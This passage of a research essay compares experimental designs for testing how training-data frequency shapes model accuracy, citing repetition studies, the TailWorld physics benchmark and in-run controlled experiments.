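The language-model experiment by Huang and colleagues has the right overall design. It changes one task's frequency, leaves the rest of training unchanged and tests on new examples. But the change amounts to adding copies of existing pairs, since the number of distinct pairs barely changes.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* made the complementary change, replacing distinct text with repeats while keeping the total amount the same. When the repeated text was mathematical, the loss on research papers and news, which the study calls OOD, hardly changed. Those two sets serve the same purpose as in-distribution accuracy in the proposed test, which is to check whether the change affected the rest of the model's performance. However, a domain is much broader than a single feature, and average loss doesn't show whether the model suddenly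 began to get certain inputs right.

A third design keeps the frequency of rare examples fixed and varies the frequency of common ones. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents TailWorld, a benchmark in which a model watches a video of two objects colliding, infers how heavy and how bouncy they are, and predicts five seconds of motion from a different starting position. Rare physical rules always make up 5% of the training examples, while a common rule is 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent. The scoring compares each prediction with two correct simulations, one under the rule in the video and one under the common rule.

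In the patch model, the common rule's frequency would make no difference, because the rare rule's share and count stay the same. If predictions drift towards the common rule as the ratio rises, the cause must be competition between rules rather than a shortage of examples. Xiao and colleagues also propose a method that picks the rule that best fits the video from a list of known rules, with an adjustable bonus of $\tau\log n_e$ for a rule seen $n_e$ times in training. At a ratio of 16 and $\tau = 1$, the rare rule has to fit 2.8 units better than the common one to be picked. Setting $\tau$ to zero removes the bonus without retraining. If that restores accuracy on the rare rules, the model had learned them but was biased against using them.

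The studies of concept frequency only show a correlation between frequency and accuracy. The driving study deliberately changes the training conditions, but it doesn't vary the number of examples of one condition while keeping the total fixed. Yang, Zhang and Bottou keep the data fixed and vary the networks.

A fuller version of the test need not be too expensive, even for a language model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted a set of controlled experiments into a single training run of a model with one billion parameters. The model scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for the same model trained without the experiments. One run could therefore contain many artificial tasks that differ in their number of distinct examples but have the same number of exposures.
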